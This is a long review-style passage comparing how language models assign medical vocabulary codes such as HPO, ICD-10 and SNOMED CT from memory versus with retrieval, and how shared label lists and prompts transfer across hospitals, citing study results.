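Hier and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the identifiers of all 18,988 HPO terms. GPT-4o got 8.8% right and Llama 9.3%. About 40% of the terms had never been used to describe a disease in the ontology's database, and the models got 0.3% of these right, which implies about 15% for the other terms. How often a term or its identifier had been used predicted success far better than the term's length or depth in the hierarchy.

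Developers can train a model to memorize codes. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* describes fine-tuning on 74,260 pairs of ICD-10 codes and descriptions, which raised exact matches from under 1% to 97%. On real clinical notes, 69.2% of the model's codes matched exactly and 87.2% were in the right category. But in *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025), models fine-tuned on HPO identifiers could not supply identifiers they had not trained on. A model fine-tuned on gene symbols had partial success with new symbols, presumably because a symbol often abbreviates the gene's name. A hospital that relied on memorized codes would have to retrain the model for each new edition of the vocabulary.

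Reasoning before answering does little to help a model recall an arbitrary string such as a diagnosis code. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave the correct ICD-9 code for the primary diagnosis of 136 of 300 MIMIC patients, compared with 128 for the older Llama 3.1. Some errors may be wrong diagnoses, since the models had to identify the diagnosis as well as recall its code.

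Results are better when the codes are common and the scoring is lenient. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* reports a test of gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, on 500 notes. Its F1 was 0.88 for finding symptoms and 0.87 for their ICD-10-CM codes, so coding added almost no errors. But the scoring compared only the first three characters of each code, so "unspecified dyspnea" (R06.00) and "shortness of breath" (R06.02) would count as the same answer.

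Born and colleagues published the most recent tests on SNOMED CT in November 2026. In one test, they marked the phrases in each discharge summary and asked the models only for the codes. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the label for 45% of the phrases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 39% and GPT-5.2 for 30%. These figures understate how often the codes were usable, because the labels came largely from the researchers' own commercial software and near misses counted as errors. Newer models may recall more codes, but rare identifiers will remain the hardest to recall as long as they seldom appear in training text.

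### Codes that do not exist and codes for the wrong concept

When a language model gives a wrong code from memory, the code can be one that doesn't exist or a real code for something else. The table divides the answers in the two studies this way. Comparing the rows for GPT-4 and the newer models doesn't measure progress, because the vocabularies and tasks differ.

| Model and task | Right code | Code that does not exist | Real code, but not the right one |
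|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ICD-10-CM codes from official descriptions | 34% | 12% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SNOMED CT codes for marked phrases | 45% | 14% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, same task | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2, same task | 30% | 14% | 56% |

Software can catch codes that don't exist because the last digit of every SNOMED CT identifier is a check digit, calculated from the others. Since 267036007 is a valid identifier, 267036008 cannot be one. Nearly all the invented codes in Born and colleagues' tables broke such formatting rules, although they write in their conclusion that about a third did. Of the distinct codes GPT-5.2 produced in the test with marked phrases, 38.2% did not exist and 36.9% were badly formed.

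The remaining cases require a list of codes for the hospital's own edition. Without retrieval, between 3.6% and 4.7% of the distinct codes were real but inactive. Some codes came from extensions, which are concepts that countries and companies add to SNOMED CT. Opus mixed in codes from Britain's National Health Service and from Kaiser Permanente, an American health company. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave LOINC codes for blood tests. A few of these were correct for the phrase but useless in a table of SNOMED CT codes.

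These checks remove only a minority of the errors. Discarding every non-existent code from GPT-4's ICD-10-CM answers would have raised the share of correct codes from 34% to about 39%. The remaining errors would still have looked like ordinary data. In an example from *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (2026), GPT-5 described O34.13 as a code for a uterine scar. It is a real code, but it is for fibroids (benign tumours of the womb) in a pregnant patient. The RSNA's code for "lung nodule" is the same kind of error, because it actually means the lung.

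When choosing codes for studies of medicines, models also gave real but wrong codes more often than non-existent ones. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* sorts 364 errors by cause. The models missed a code in 268 cases and used a different coding system in 62. Eighteen codes were well formed but unrelated to the intended concept, and five were malformed or did not exist.

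Sometimes a model's code differs from the label because the vocabulary has changed. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a test in which a model could obtain the descriptions of the correct ICD-10 codes but had to write the codes itself, and its F1 reached only 0.44. The paper's example of a near miss is an answer of M54.50 where the label was M54.5. Both codes mean low back pain, but the American edition replaced M54.5 with M54.50 and two other codes in October 2021, so the model's answer would have been wrong on an older record and acceptable on a current one.

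A program can catch some real but wrong codes by also asking the model for the concept's name. If that name doesn't match the code's official name, either the name or the code is wrong. This would not help when the model has chosen the wrong concept but recalled its code correctly.

### Retrieving candidates

Developers can avoid most errors in recalling codes by having the model choose from codes that a search program has retrieved, as some entrants in the SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge did. In *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations*, Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) tested a simple version of this method with HPO terms.

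1. BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical papers, converts the phrase into a vector (an embedding like those in GRASP). It has already done the same for 30,234 HPO names and synonyms.
2. A program compares the phrase's vector with all the others by cosine similarity, the measure Sohn's team used to compare hospitals' wording. The nearest entry is "Absent knee jerk reflex", at 0.96. "Absent ankle reflexes" scores 0.95.
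3. The program puts the 20 nearest entries and their identifiers into a prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo chooses "Absent ankle reflexes".
4. The model returns the identifier beside that entry. Software can then reject any answer that is not among the 20.

The nearest vector was wrong because the two phrases share "absent" and "jerk" but name different body parts. The difference matters to a doctor because the two reflexes depend on different nerve roots. For "pale fundi", which describes the back of the eye, BioBERT's nearest entry was "Pale eyelashes", and the language model chose "Depigmented fundus". A language model is good at this kind of choice, which doesn't require it to remember any identifiers.

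The researchers tested this on 1,820 signs and symptoms from published summaries of 236 inherited neurological diseases. GPT-4o was right for 62% of them from memory and 85% with retrieval. Retrieval raised GPT-3.5 Turbo from 51% to 88%. Choosing BioBERT's nearest entry, without a language model, was right for 69%. When a model working from memory made an error, it had usually named the right concept or a close one but given the wrong identifier.

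GPT-4o's 62% is far above the 8.8% in the test of all HPO terms, probably because these summaries mostly mention well-known signs. The scores are also somewhat generous. An expert had removed 203 phrases that were vague or hard to map. If all of them had counted as failures, the best result would have been 79% instead of 88%. The experts who judged the answers also considered GPT-3.5 Turbo's output on whether two terms meant the same, although it was one of the models being tested.

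A model cannot choose an entry that the search did not return, so the quality of retrieval limits the result. In the phenotype study, accuracy rose until the prompt contained 20 candidates and then levelled off. Born and colleagues retrieved only five candidates and indexed SNOMED CT concepts only by their official names, without synonyms. Their search therefore had to match an abbreviation such as "SOB" to a name like "Dyspnea (finding)". This may partly explain their low scores with retrieval.

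Retrieval did nearly eliminate invented codes in those tests. GPT-5.2 produced none, and Opus and Sonnet produced one each. The score for matching codes and phrases also rose, from 0.090 to 0.146 for Opus. Opus's F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.23, but the two figures are probably not comparable. The 0.61 seems to include phrases that Opus found but coded wrongly, because Opus chose the right code for only 45% of phrases even when the researchers had marked them.

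### SNOMED CT terms and existing mapping tools

Berkowitz, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Biomedical Text Normalization through Generative Modeling*, applied a similar method, RAGnorm, to SNOMED CT. They took three lists of terms from the records of their institution, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, and had GPT-4 write ten synonyms for each term. They then tested how well each method mapped the synonyms back to the original concepts. The table shows the average number of steps in the SNOMED CT hierarchy between a method's answer and the right concept, so lower is better.

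| Method | 106 cancer terms | 750 random terms | 4,747 common terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by words | 1.02 | 1.98 | 2.37 |
| GPT-4 from memory | 3.11 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| GPT-4 with the whole list in the prompt | 0.24 | 2.11 | not tested |
| Nearest vector | 0.51 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| RAGnorm | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The codes GPT-4 recalled from memory were further from the right concept than those found by simple word matching. Putting the whole list in the prompt worked for 106 terms but worked poorly for 750, which is one reason to retrieve a shorter list first. RAGnorm retrieves roughly the square root of the number of terms in the list, which is about 10 candidates for the smallest list and 69 for the largest.

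RAGnorm's advantage over the nearest vector shrank as the lists grew, from 59% fewer steps on the cancer terms to 23% fewer on the common ones. The full vocabulary is far larger and has many near neighbours, so a hospital using all of it would probably find the task harder. The average distance also doesn't show how large the individual errors were. A score of 0.90 could mean that nearly every answer was one step off, or that 70% were exact and the rest were three steps off.

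GPT-4 both wrote the synonyms and interpreted them, which weakens the test. Notes contain misspellings and local abbreviations that a model is unlikely to write when asked for synonyms. A better check used adverse reactions from drug labels, which experts had mapped to MedDRA, a vocabulary for side effects. RAGnorm had an F1 of 0.88 on these, compared with 0.81 for choosing the nearest vector.

Dobbins added a language model before and after the mapping tools that researchers already use. To raise recall, the model first writes up to three alternative phrasings of a term. For "T2DM", it might write "type 2 diabetes mellitus", which a dictionary is more likely to contain. The mapping tool looks up all the versions. To restore precision, the language model then checks each UMLS concept the tool returns against the surrounding text and discards those that don't fit.

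Dobbins combined four tools, including MetaMapLite, a faster version of MetaMap, with two older language models and tested the combinations on 5,523 mentions of diseases and conditions in biomedical abstracts. F1 rose by 7 to 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 12 to 22 points with Vicuna, a small open model with 13 billion parameters. Judging candidates one at a time worked better than choosing from a list, but it requires a separate model call for each candidate, which is slow for a large archive of notes.

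Using the surrounding text is an advantage over the phenotype retriever and RAGnorm, which process only the phrase and so could not tell whether "MS" meant morphine or multiple sclerosis. *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* (2026) describes another solution, in which the system translates the text into English and expands abbreviations, using the name of the hospital department, before it searches SNOMED CT.

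Retrieval can work well even without a language model. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026) tested 33 models on matching 437 Brazilian Portuguese search phrases to a primary-care classification of about 1,300 categories. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.43 from memory and between 0.70 and 0.74 with search results. Taking the first search result without a model gave 0.80, and the best model, GPT-4.5, reached 0.87. With this small vocabulary and its good list of synonyms (73,563 entries), most of the gain came from the search, and a poorly chosen model did worse than the first search result alone.

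Giving a model the codes also doesn't teach it the rules for using them. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* (2026) tested GPT-5 on extracting German procedure codes from reports of brain tumour operations. Adding the official catalogue to the prompt reduced invented codes but did not increase the number of correctly coded cases, whereas adding detailed coding rules or sample phrases did.

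Some systems use the code a model recalls when retrieval finds no close match. The pipeline in *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the model's code with one of ten retrieved candidates, but keeps the original code if the nearest candidate's similarity is below 0.9. Phrases with no close match are likely to include local abbreviations and unusual findings, for which recalled codes are least reliable. It would be safer to leave these phrases uncoded or send them to a person.

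### Codes in the Synthetic Hospital benchmark

In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) used both approaches in one pipeline. They built records for 1,268 fictional patients from medical exam questions, so researchers could test models without access to private data. Kimi 2.5, a language model, extracted the diagnoses and findings from each question and suggested codes.

The pipeline discards every SNOMED CT identifier that the model proposes and maps the names instead. It makes four passes, each covering only the names that the previous ones left unmapped:

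1. It looks for an exact match among SNOMED CT's names and synonyms.
2. For diagnoses, it converts the ICD-10-CM code to SNOMED CT with a published map.
3. It accepts near-exact spellings, with a similarity of at least 0.95 for diagnoses and 0.90 for findings.
4. It takes the nearest vector from SapBERT, a model trained on medical synonyms, if the similarity is at least 0.70 for diagnoses or 0.65 for findings.

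This process cannot produce an invented code, and it assigned a code to 88.0% of the diagnoses and 97.5% of the findings. These figures measure coverage, not accuracy. The last pass accepts the nearest vector without a language model to check it, and in the phenotype study, this kind of unchecked match turned "absent ankle jerks" into a knee reflex. SapBERT may make fewer such errors than BioBERT because its developers trained it to place synonyms close together.

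Park and colleagues were less strict with ICD-10-CM. Their pipeline accepts the model's suggested code if the official table lists it as billable, without comparing the code's description with the diagnosis. It accepted codes for 83.2% of 53,746 mentions this way. For another 7.3%, the suggested code failed the check and the pipeline found no match by name, so it kept the code and flagged it.

In one of the paper's examples, a man with type 2 diabetes arrives with thirst, frequent urination and confusion, and the pipeline gives his very high blood sugar the code E11.01, which is for the condition with coma. Park and colleagues mention no coma, so E11.00, the code for the condition without coma, appears to be better. The mistake doesn't affect the benchmark's diagnosis scores, which compare only the first three characters, but it would matter on a bill or in a study of diabetic coma. It could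 also carry over into SNOMED CT, since the second pass relies on the ICD-10-CM code.

None of the three mapping studies tested hospital notes. Their phrases came from disease summaries, synonyms written by GPT-4, drug labels and research abstracts. Soroush and colleagues used code descriptions from a single health system, Born and colleagues used notes from the Boston hospital, and Synthetic Hospital consists of rewritten exam questions. These studies show that retrieval is more reliable than recall, but they do not measure how much accuracy either method would lose at another hospital.

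## One list of labels given to language models at several hospitals

Hospitals can avoid most of the problems with codes by giving a language model a short list of labels and asking which ones apply to each note, instead of asking it for codes.

There is a strong argument for giving language models at several hospitals the same short list of labels. Developers turned to large vocabularies partly because their programs could not match "winded" to "dyspnoea" without a supplied list of synonyms. Language models have learned most of these synonyms from their training text, so they can go straight from a sentence to the label "shortness of breath". They can do this without labelled notes from any hospital, so they don't pick up one hospital's headings and templates the way a fine-tuned model can. People also agree more often when they choose from a short list than when they assign codes, which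 gives developers better labels to test against. If the argument holds, two hospitals that want comparable data need to share only a list and a prompt.

Four research groups published tests of parts of this argument in 2025 and 2026, each with notes from more than one hospital.

### Eleven symptoms in Boston and Indiana

In *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text* (2025), McMurry, Phelan and colleagues had language models search emergency department notes for 11 symptoms of respiratory infection, such as cough, fatigue and shortness of breath. Three experts at Boston Children's Hospital first wrote an annotation guideline defining what counts as each symptom. A note can mention a symptom without reporting it, as in "Use albuterol inhaler as needed for difficulty breathing", which only tells the patient what to do if the symptom occurs.

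The researchers turned the guideline into five prompts. The shortest only told the model to act as a chart reviewer, and the longest listed synonyms and criteria for every symptom. They chose the best prompt for each model on 103 Boston notes and tested it on 202 others. Then they ran GPT-4, with the same prompt, on 308 notes from 21 emergency departments in Indiana. For comparison, they checked the ICD-10 codes that clinicians had recorded when patients left the emergency department against lists of codes that the experts had matched to the guideline.

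| Method | F1 in Boston | F1 in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.0% | not tested |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 83.5% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 81.7% | not tested |
| Clinicians' ICD-10 codes | 45.1% | 26.9% |

GPT-4 was no less accurate at the second hospital, and the billing codes did badly at both. The codes' results don't show that a vocabulary is a poor way to record symptoms, because ICD-10 has codes for the symptoms and clinicians often hadn't entered them. Every patient in the study had a diagnosis of COVID-19, and a clinician who has coded the disease has little reason to code the cough as well. Testing the vocabulary itself would require people or a model to assign codes from the notes. When gpt-oss-120B did that for cardiorespiratory symptoms, it was almost as accurate as when it named the symptoms, although the scoring was lenient.

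The Indiana notes may also have been easier than ordinary notes. The researchers used cTAKES, the dictionary program in several eMERGE algorithms, to pick notes so that rare symptoms would appear often enough. Notes that described a symptom only in words missing from its dictionary were therefore less likely to be included, and local wording matters most in those notes. Choosing notes with many symptoms also raises precision, since there are fewer chances for a false alarm. And 308 notes from 21 departments is about 15 each, too few to reveal a department where GPT-4 did poorly.

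The experts at each site agreed closely on the labels, with a mean kappa of 0.96. This agreement supports the argument for short lists, but it also reflects the guideline, which the Boston experts revised through repeated rounds of independent labelling and discussion.

The best prompt differed by model. GPT-4 did best with one that spelled out what to include for each symptom, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did best with the shortest prompt. The researchers tested only GPT-4 in Indiana, so a hospital there that could not use it would have had no tested prompt to copy.

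### Five findings at six radiology departments

*Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025) describes a simpler task at more places. Six American institutions used one prompt to detect five findings in radiology reports: liver metastases, bleeding around the brain, pneumonia, neck fracture and progression of glioma, a brain tumour. Each centre collected 500 reports, 100 per finding, according to Klenske in the daily newspaper of the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting. Ridley explains in *LLMs perform well for annotating radiology reports* that researchers at the Mayo Clinic wrote the prompt and sent every site a script that ran a model locally. Investigators at each hospital supplied the reference labels.

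The published summary reports high consistency across sites but gives no scores. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multi-Institutional Radiology Report Annotation* (Moassefi, Folio and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference abstract from the same project, gives accuracy for four of the hospitals. At that stage, the sites could run different models.

| Hospital | Model | Average accuracy over the five findings |
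|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | Llama 3.1 70B, two configurations | 0.904 and 0.936 |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | Llama 3.1 70B, two configurations | 0.912 and 0.932 |
| University of California, San Francisco | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.910 |
| University of California, San Francisco | GPT-4o | 0.926 |
| University of California, San Francisco | Llama 3 | 0.844 |
| Emory University | Llama 3 70B | 0.657 |
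| Mayo Clinic | small Llama 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Mayo Clinic | small Llama 3.1 tuned to answer questions | 0.95 |

The same large model scored between 0.90 and 0.94 at three hospitals. This is good evidence that a prompt written in Minnesota can work about as well in Boston and San Francisco without local training.

Emory's low score has at least two possible causes. It used an older model, which also did worse than newer ones in San Francisco. Its reports were older and written by more radiologists than those at the other centres, according to *Clinical Applications of LLMs in Radiology* (*Diagnostic Imaging*, 2025). The article's author, who co-moderated a conference session on the study, adds that accuracy still varied between centres after they harmonized their methods, and that a lower score often reflected more variable report structure.

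Scores vary as widely within the Mayo Clinic as they do between hospitals. The small Llama model scored 0.62 there, and its accuracy on one of the five findings was 0.04. That is far worse than guessing, so the model probably gave most of its answers in the wrong form. Moassefi and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model wrote a long explanation instead of the required "Yes" or "No", even though the explanations were usually correct. A version of the small model tuned to answer questions scored 0.95. The accuracy scores therefore partly reflect how well a model follows the format, not just how well it reads reports.

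Pneumonia was harder than the other findings, which Klenske attributes to ambiguity in the reports. A radiologist can usually see whether a neck is broken, but an opacity on a chest X-ray may be an infection, fluid or collapsed lung, and the radiologist will often hedge in the report. A yes-or-no question then needs a rule for hedged answers, as RadGraph's uncertain category did.

Moassefi and colleagues suggest that prompting removes the need for federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging their notes. That may be true for yes-or-no questions, but it is less likely for tasks such as marking phrases and the relations between them. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), models trained jointly by several sites did better on outside test notes than both prompted models and models trained at one site. In one comparison, the F1 for relations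 was 0.713 with federated training and 0.659 with single-site training. Labelled examples teach a model where a phrase should end, which is hard to describe in a prompt.

### Fifteen models in three countries

*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 15 models that hospitals can download and run themselves. The models were tested with six prompting methods on six tasks at university hospitals in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic. Each task had its own list of fields to fill, such as tumour grade or the number of brain infarcts.

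Each score is an average over a task's fields. For fields with fixed answers, the score is a form of accuracy, and for free text, it measures how similar two phrases are in meaning. The researchers used the same measures to compare pairs of human annotators.

| Task | Reports | Best model's score | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer in the liver (Dutch) | 864 | 0.89 | one annotator |
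| Liver tumours (Dutch) | 289 | 0.95 | one annotator |
| Brain scans in dementia care (Dutch) | 948 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Soft-tissue tumours (English) | 300 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Soft-tissue tumours (Dutch) | 327 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Melanomas (Dutch) | 1,252 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Sarcomas (Czech) | 80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Only the soft-tissue tumour task ran at two hospitals, Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Leeds Teaching Hospitals, so the other rows don't measure transfer between hospitals. The best score was 0.06 lower on the Dutch reports, and agreement between annotators was 0.05 lower. As with the chest X-ray reports from Boston and Stanford, the labels could account for much of the drop in score.

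For tumour grade, the annotators agreed about equally often on English and Dutch reports (0.73 and 0.72), but the best model's score fell from 0.83 to 0.61. Differences in annotator agreement therefore cannot account for all of the drop in scores. For tumour location, the score hardly changed, from 0.92 to 0.90. If the free-text scoring gave partial credit for related answers, tumour location and disease type may also look easier to transfer than they are. A researcher counting patients with one kind of tumour in both countries would still have to decide which phrases mean the same disease, which a shared code would make unnecessary.

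These scores are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of 90 combinations of model and prompting method, chosen using the same reports it was scored on. The best combination also differed between the two hospitals. Even so, capable models scored similarly. Averaged over the tasks, models with more than 150 billion parameters scored 0.78, those with 4 to 40 billion scored 0.77, and those with fewer than 4 billion scored 0.57. Specialized medical models did no better than general ones.

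Spaanderman and colleagues conclude that the type of task mattered more than model size or prompting method, and they advise researchers to define each field and its allowed answers before trying several large models. In their liver tumour task, for example, the first prompts exposed gaps and ambiguities in the human labels, so the team revised both the prompt and the labels. These revisions probably contributed to the score of 0.95, and they make it less independent of the model than it looks.

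### Berlin's templates in Munich

A label list can also cover a whole archive. Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, wrote 150 report templates at the Charité hospital in Berlin and tested them at the Technical University of Munich. Each template lists the sections of a structured report, such as one for a chest CT scan. The language model gpt-oss-120B reads a free-text report, chooses the kind of imaging, the type of examination and the template, in that order, and then copies the content into the template's sections. Software restricts the model to the listed options at each step, so it cannot invent a template.

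The developers used a controlled vocabulary, ICD-10, to decide what the list should contain. They had the model assign each of 10,000 Charité reports a code for the main diagnosis. Two radiologists then used the diagnosis counts to design the templates, adding a specialized one when a group of diagnoses made up more than 5% of the reports for a type of examination.

In Munich, the same two radiologists decided which templates were best for 914 randomly chosen reports. The pipeline's choice counted as acceptable if it came from the right family of templates.

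| Munich reports | Number | Best templates chosen | Acceptable templates chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 914 | 74.4% | 82.3% |
| One body region | 766 | 83.0% | 87.7% |
| Several body regions | 148 | 29.7% | 54.1% |

The pipeline has to choose more templates when a report covers several regions, so some drop in accuracy was inevitable. If it chose correctly for each region 83% of the time, it would get every template right in about 69% of reports with two regions and 57% of those with three. The actual figure was only 29.7%. Puttkammer and colleagues say they built each template around one main disease, so a patient with several diseases on one scan has no single correct template. Raising the model's reasoning effort hardly changed the result, which also suggests that the problem is the list of templates rather than the model's reading.

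Some errors on single regions also seem to come from unclear boundaries between labels. In the most common one, the pipeline filed a postoperative X-ray of a limb under "pelvis". An X-ray of a hip replacement could plausibly go under either heading. The radiologists who judged the answer had designed the templates and knew what they meant by each heading, while the model had only a short description.

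Five radiology residents checked the content by correcting the pipeline's output for 920 reports that had a suitable template. They left 88.7% of 24,638 fields unchanged and corrected about three per report. Many of the unchanged fields held only the placeholder "not mentioned", which is easier to get right than a finding. Every field was correct in 7.6% of the X-ray reports and 25.6% of the CT reports. The residents started from the model's text, which may have made them more likely to accept it, and nobody measured how often two residents would make the same corrections.

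The residents found invented content in only 11 of the 920 reports. Omissions were the most common fault in the lowest-scoring reports, and Puttkammer and colleagues consider these easier to deal with because a missing statement leaves a visible placeholder. But the placeholder looks the same whether the radiologist never mentioned a finding or the model skipped it, so a researcher who has only the structured archive can't tell which happened.

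The pipeline then produced structured output for 2.1 million reports in Munich's archive, which took about 1,680 hours on one processor. If the test sample is representative, more than half a million reports in the archive have either no template or one that isn't the best. The loss from the move is also unknown, because all the testing took place in Munich.

These templates standardize which section a finding goes in, but not its wording. Someone searching the archive for pleural effusions can look in the same section of every chest CT report, but must still search for each German phrase that means an effusion or map the text to codes.

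### What the hospitals shared

The four projects shared different things, and different people judged the results.

| Project | Shared across hospitals | Who set the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| McMurry and colleagues | 11 labels, guideline, GPT-4 and its prompt | pairs of experts, each pair labelling its own site's notes |
| *Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* | five questions and a prompt, later also one model | investigators at each hospital |
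| Spaanderman and colleagues (soft-tissue tumours) | the list of fields and the software | two annotators, who then agreed on a consensus |
| Puttkammer and colleagues | 150 templates, the prompts and the model | the two radiologists who designed the templates; residents correcting the output |

When local staff label their own hospital's reports, differences in their standards can look like differences in the model's performance. If one hospital's investigator counts "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia and another's does not, the same answer from the same model will be right at one hospital and wrong at the other. Accuracy was above 0.90 at three radiology departments for most findings, so labelling standards can have had little effect on those results. For pneumonia, the labellers could be as responsible as the model for differences in accuracy.

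In the two studies with the best evidence of transfer, hospitals used the same model. Many hospitals could not all use the same model because their contracts, privacy rules and equipment differ.

### Three prompts and two models on the same notes

Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, kept the labels the same and changed the prompt or the model. The notes were all MIMIC discharge summaries from one Boston hospital, so any difference in the output had to come from the system.

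The model had to answer 17 questions, such as whether the patient had an acute kidney injury or lived alone, with "yes", "no" or "not documented". It also had to choose the main reason for admission from 47 labels, including heart failure, stroke and several categories for "other" problems. Murin wrote three prompts for this list of labels. One describes the task in prose, one has the model find evidence in the note before answering, and one is a questionnaire. Each ran on the same 1,500 notes with both GPT-5.4 and its much smaller version, GPT-5.4 nano.

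| What changed | Median kappa on the 17 questions | Median kappa after merging "no" and "not documented" | Notes given a different main admission reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt, with the small model | 0.69 | 0.81 | 26–32% |
| The prompt, with the larger model | 0.68 | 0.91 | 11–12% |
| The model, with the same prompt | 0.32–0.43 | 0.68–0.70 | 46–48% |

A median kappa of about 0.69 means that rewording the instructions changed many answers even though the questions stayed the same. On the three-way answers, the larger model was no more consistent than the small one overall, but the difference varied by question. With the larger model, kappa between the prompts was 0.42 higher for cognitive impairment and 0.40 lower for acute kidney injury.

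The main admission reason depended much more on the model than on the prompt. A new prompt changed it on about one note in eight with the larger model and on more than one in four with the smaller model. Switching between the two models changed it on close to half of the notes.

### Absence and silence

The prompts disagreed on the 17 questions mostly about whether the answer was "no" or "not documented". For example, the answer should be "no" if the note records that the patient denies drinking alcohol, and "not documented" if it has no information about alcohol. In a larger set of 6,500 notes that Murin ran through the small model, 68.6% of the disagreements were between these two answers, 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no".

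Murin then merged "no" and "not documented" into one answer, which removed that 68.6%. Merging any two answers raises agreement between people or programs, so the fall in the count proves little by itself. Kappa also rose, most of all for the larger model. Murin did not rerun the models with a two-answer question, which might have given different results.

Part of the disagreement comes from the prompts, which defined "no" differently. Under the prose prompt, a patient with sudden confusion but no dementia should get "no" for cognitive impairment. The evidence-first prompt allows either "no" or "not documented" for the same patient. With the first version of the questionnaire, the small model answered "no" far too often. Murin had the larger model rewrite it, and the final version warns against inferring "no" from an uncomplicated stay or a routine discharge. On the notes used for the revision,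 this cut the disagreements it targeted from 547 to 75, so a written rule can settle many of these cases, at least in those notes.

Whether hospitals should merge "no" and "not mentioned" into one answer depends on the document. A radiologist who reports on a scan of an injured neck has looked for a fracture, so a report that mentions none almost certainly means there was none. *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation* used a model to find normal head scans and allowed it to answer only "yes" or "no/not mentioned", which was reasonable for that purpose. A discharge summary that never mentions dementia is much weaker evidence that the patient doesn't have it. A researcher who needs a comparison group of patients without dementia would want the summaries that rule it out, and merging the answers makes them indistinguishable from summaries that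 don't mention it.

Systems that link phrases to codes largely avoid this problem, though large vocabularies do not solve it. If a note does not mention alcohol, such a system has nothing to code, so it cannot record an absence by mistake. Developers who use a label list could get the same protection by requiring the model to quote the words behind every "no" and having software check that those words are in the note. Murin's system stored quoted or paraphrased evidence for each note but did not use it this way.

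### Hospitals that share labels and run different models

The difference between the two models matters most for hospitals that pool data. If two hospitals treated identical patients and used the same list and prompt, but one ran the small model and the other the larger one, they would record a different main reason for almost half of their admissions.

The errors would not cancel out over many patients, because the models use the labels at different rates. The small model put 44% of its labels into "other" categories and the larger one 26%. Fractures made up 0.3% of the small model's labels and 2.9% of the larger one's, and elective operations made up 3.5% and 8.9%. A researcher comparing hospitals that used different models could conclude that one treated about ten times as many fractures as the other.

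The same break can occur within one hospital. Companies replace their models, so a hospital that extracts data every year may see its recorded admission reasons shift even if its patients have not changed. Murin recommends that users keep the model version fixed and test the output again whenever the model changes.

Murin measured whether the labels were consistent, not whether they were correct. Nobody labelled the notes, so three prompts that agree may all be wrong, and the larger model may usually be right when the two models differ. If each note has one correct main reason, at least one model is wrong whenever they differ. Their error rates must then add up to at least 46%, so the worse model is wrong on at least 23% of notes. These minimums don't apply where two reasons are equally defensible, and in such cases the list needs a rule for choosing between them.

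Two hospitals would probably differ less if they ran models of similar ability. Both of Murin's models came from one company, but one was far smaller, and the study did not compare similar models from different companies. Fine-tuning on labelled notes would probably also reduce the differences. Checking each model against the same human labels would limit them directly, because two models that each match the labels on 95% of the notes can differ on at most 10%. The problem is therefore greatest for hospitals that adopt a list without testing their own model on it.

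Murin used billing codes as a rough outside check on one question, acute kidney injury. The models found it in 14% to 17% of the notes, depending on the prompt, and 15% of the notes had a billing code for it. The kappa between the two was about 0.77. Codes did far worse in McMurry and colleagues' study of symptoms, presumably because American hospitals have much more reason to bill for a kidney injury than for a sore throat.

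### A label list is a small vocabulary

A label list is a controlled vocabulary without identifiers, so it differs from SNOMED CT mainly in size. A short list avoids disagreements over near-equivalent codes, but someone has to decide which findings each label covers.

Language models did well across hospitals when the label was a concrete finding with a clear boundary, such as a cough or a fractured neck. They did worse on pneumonia, on the choice between templates and on the main reason for admission. In these cases, a reader who understands every word of the note may still be unsure which label to use. Murin's prompts agreed best on sharply defined reasons for admission, such as pulmonary embolism, and worst on the "other" categories. For the patient's condition at discharge, they gave the same answer on only 70% to 84% of notes, and much of the confusion was between "unchanged" and more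 specific answers such as "stable". The annotators in the SNOMED CT competition had trouble with the same words. Radiologists had similar trouble with airspace opacity, one of the 12 labels in the REVEAL-CXR dataset.

Language models have removed much of the need for lists of synonyms, but they still need definitions of the labels. A hospital no longer needs a dictionary of local phrases to recognize shortness of breath, which supports using short lists, but sharing only the label names is not enough. McMurry and colleagues shared a guideline that three experts had tested on each other. Murin's three prompts used the same label names with slightly different rules, and the rules changed the answers.

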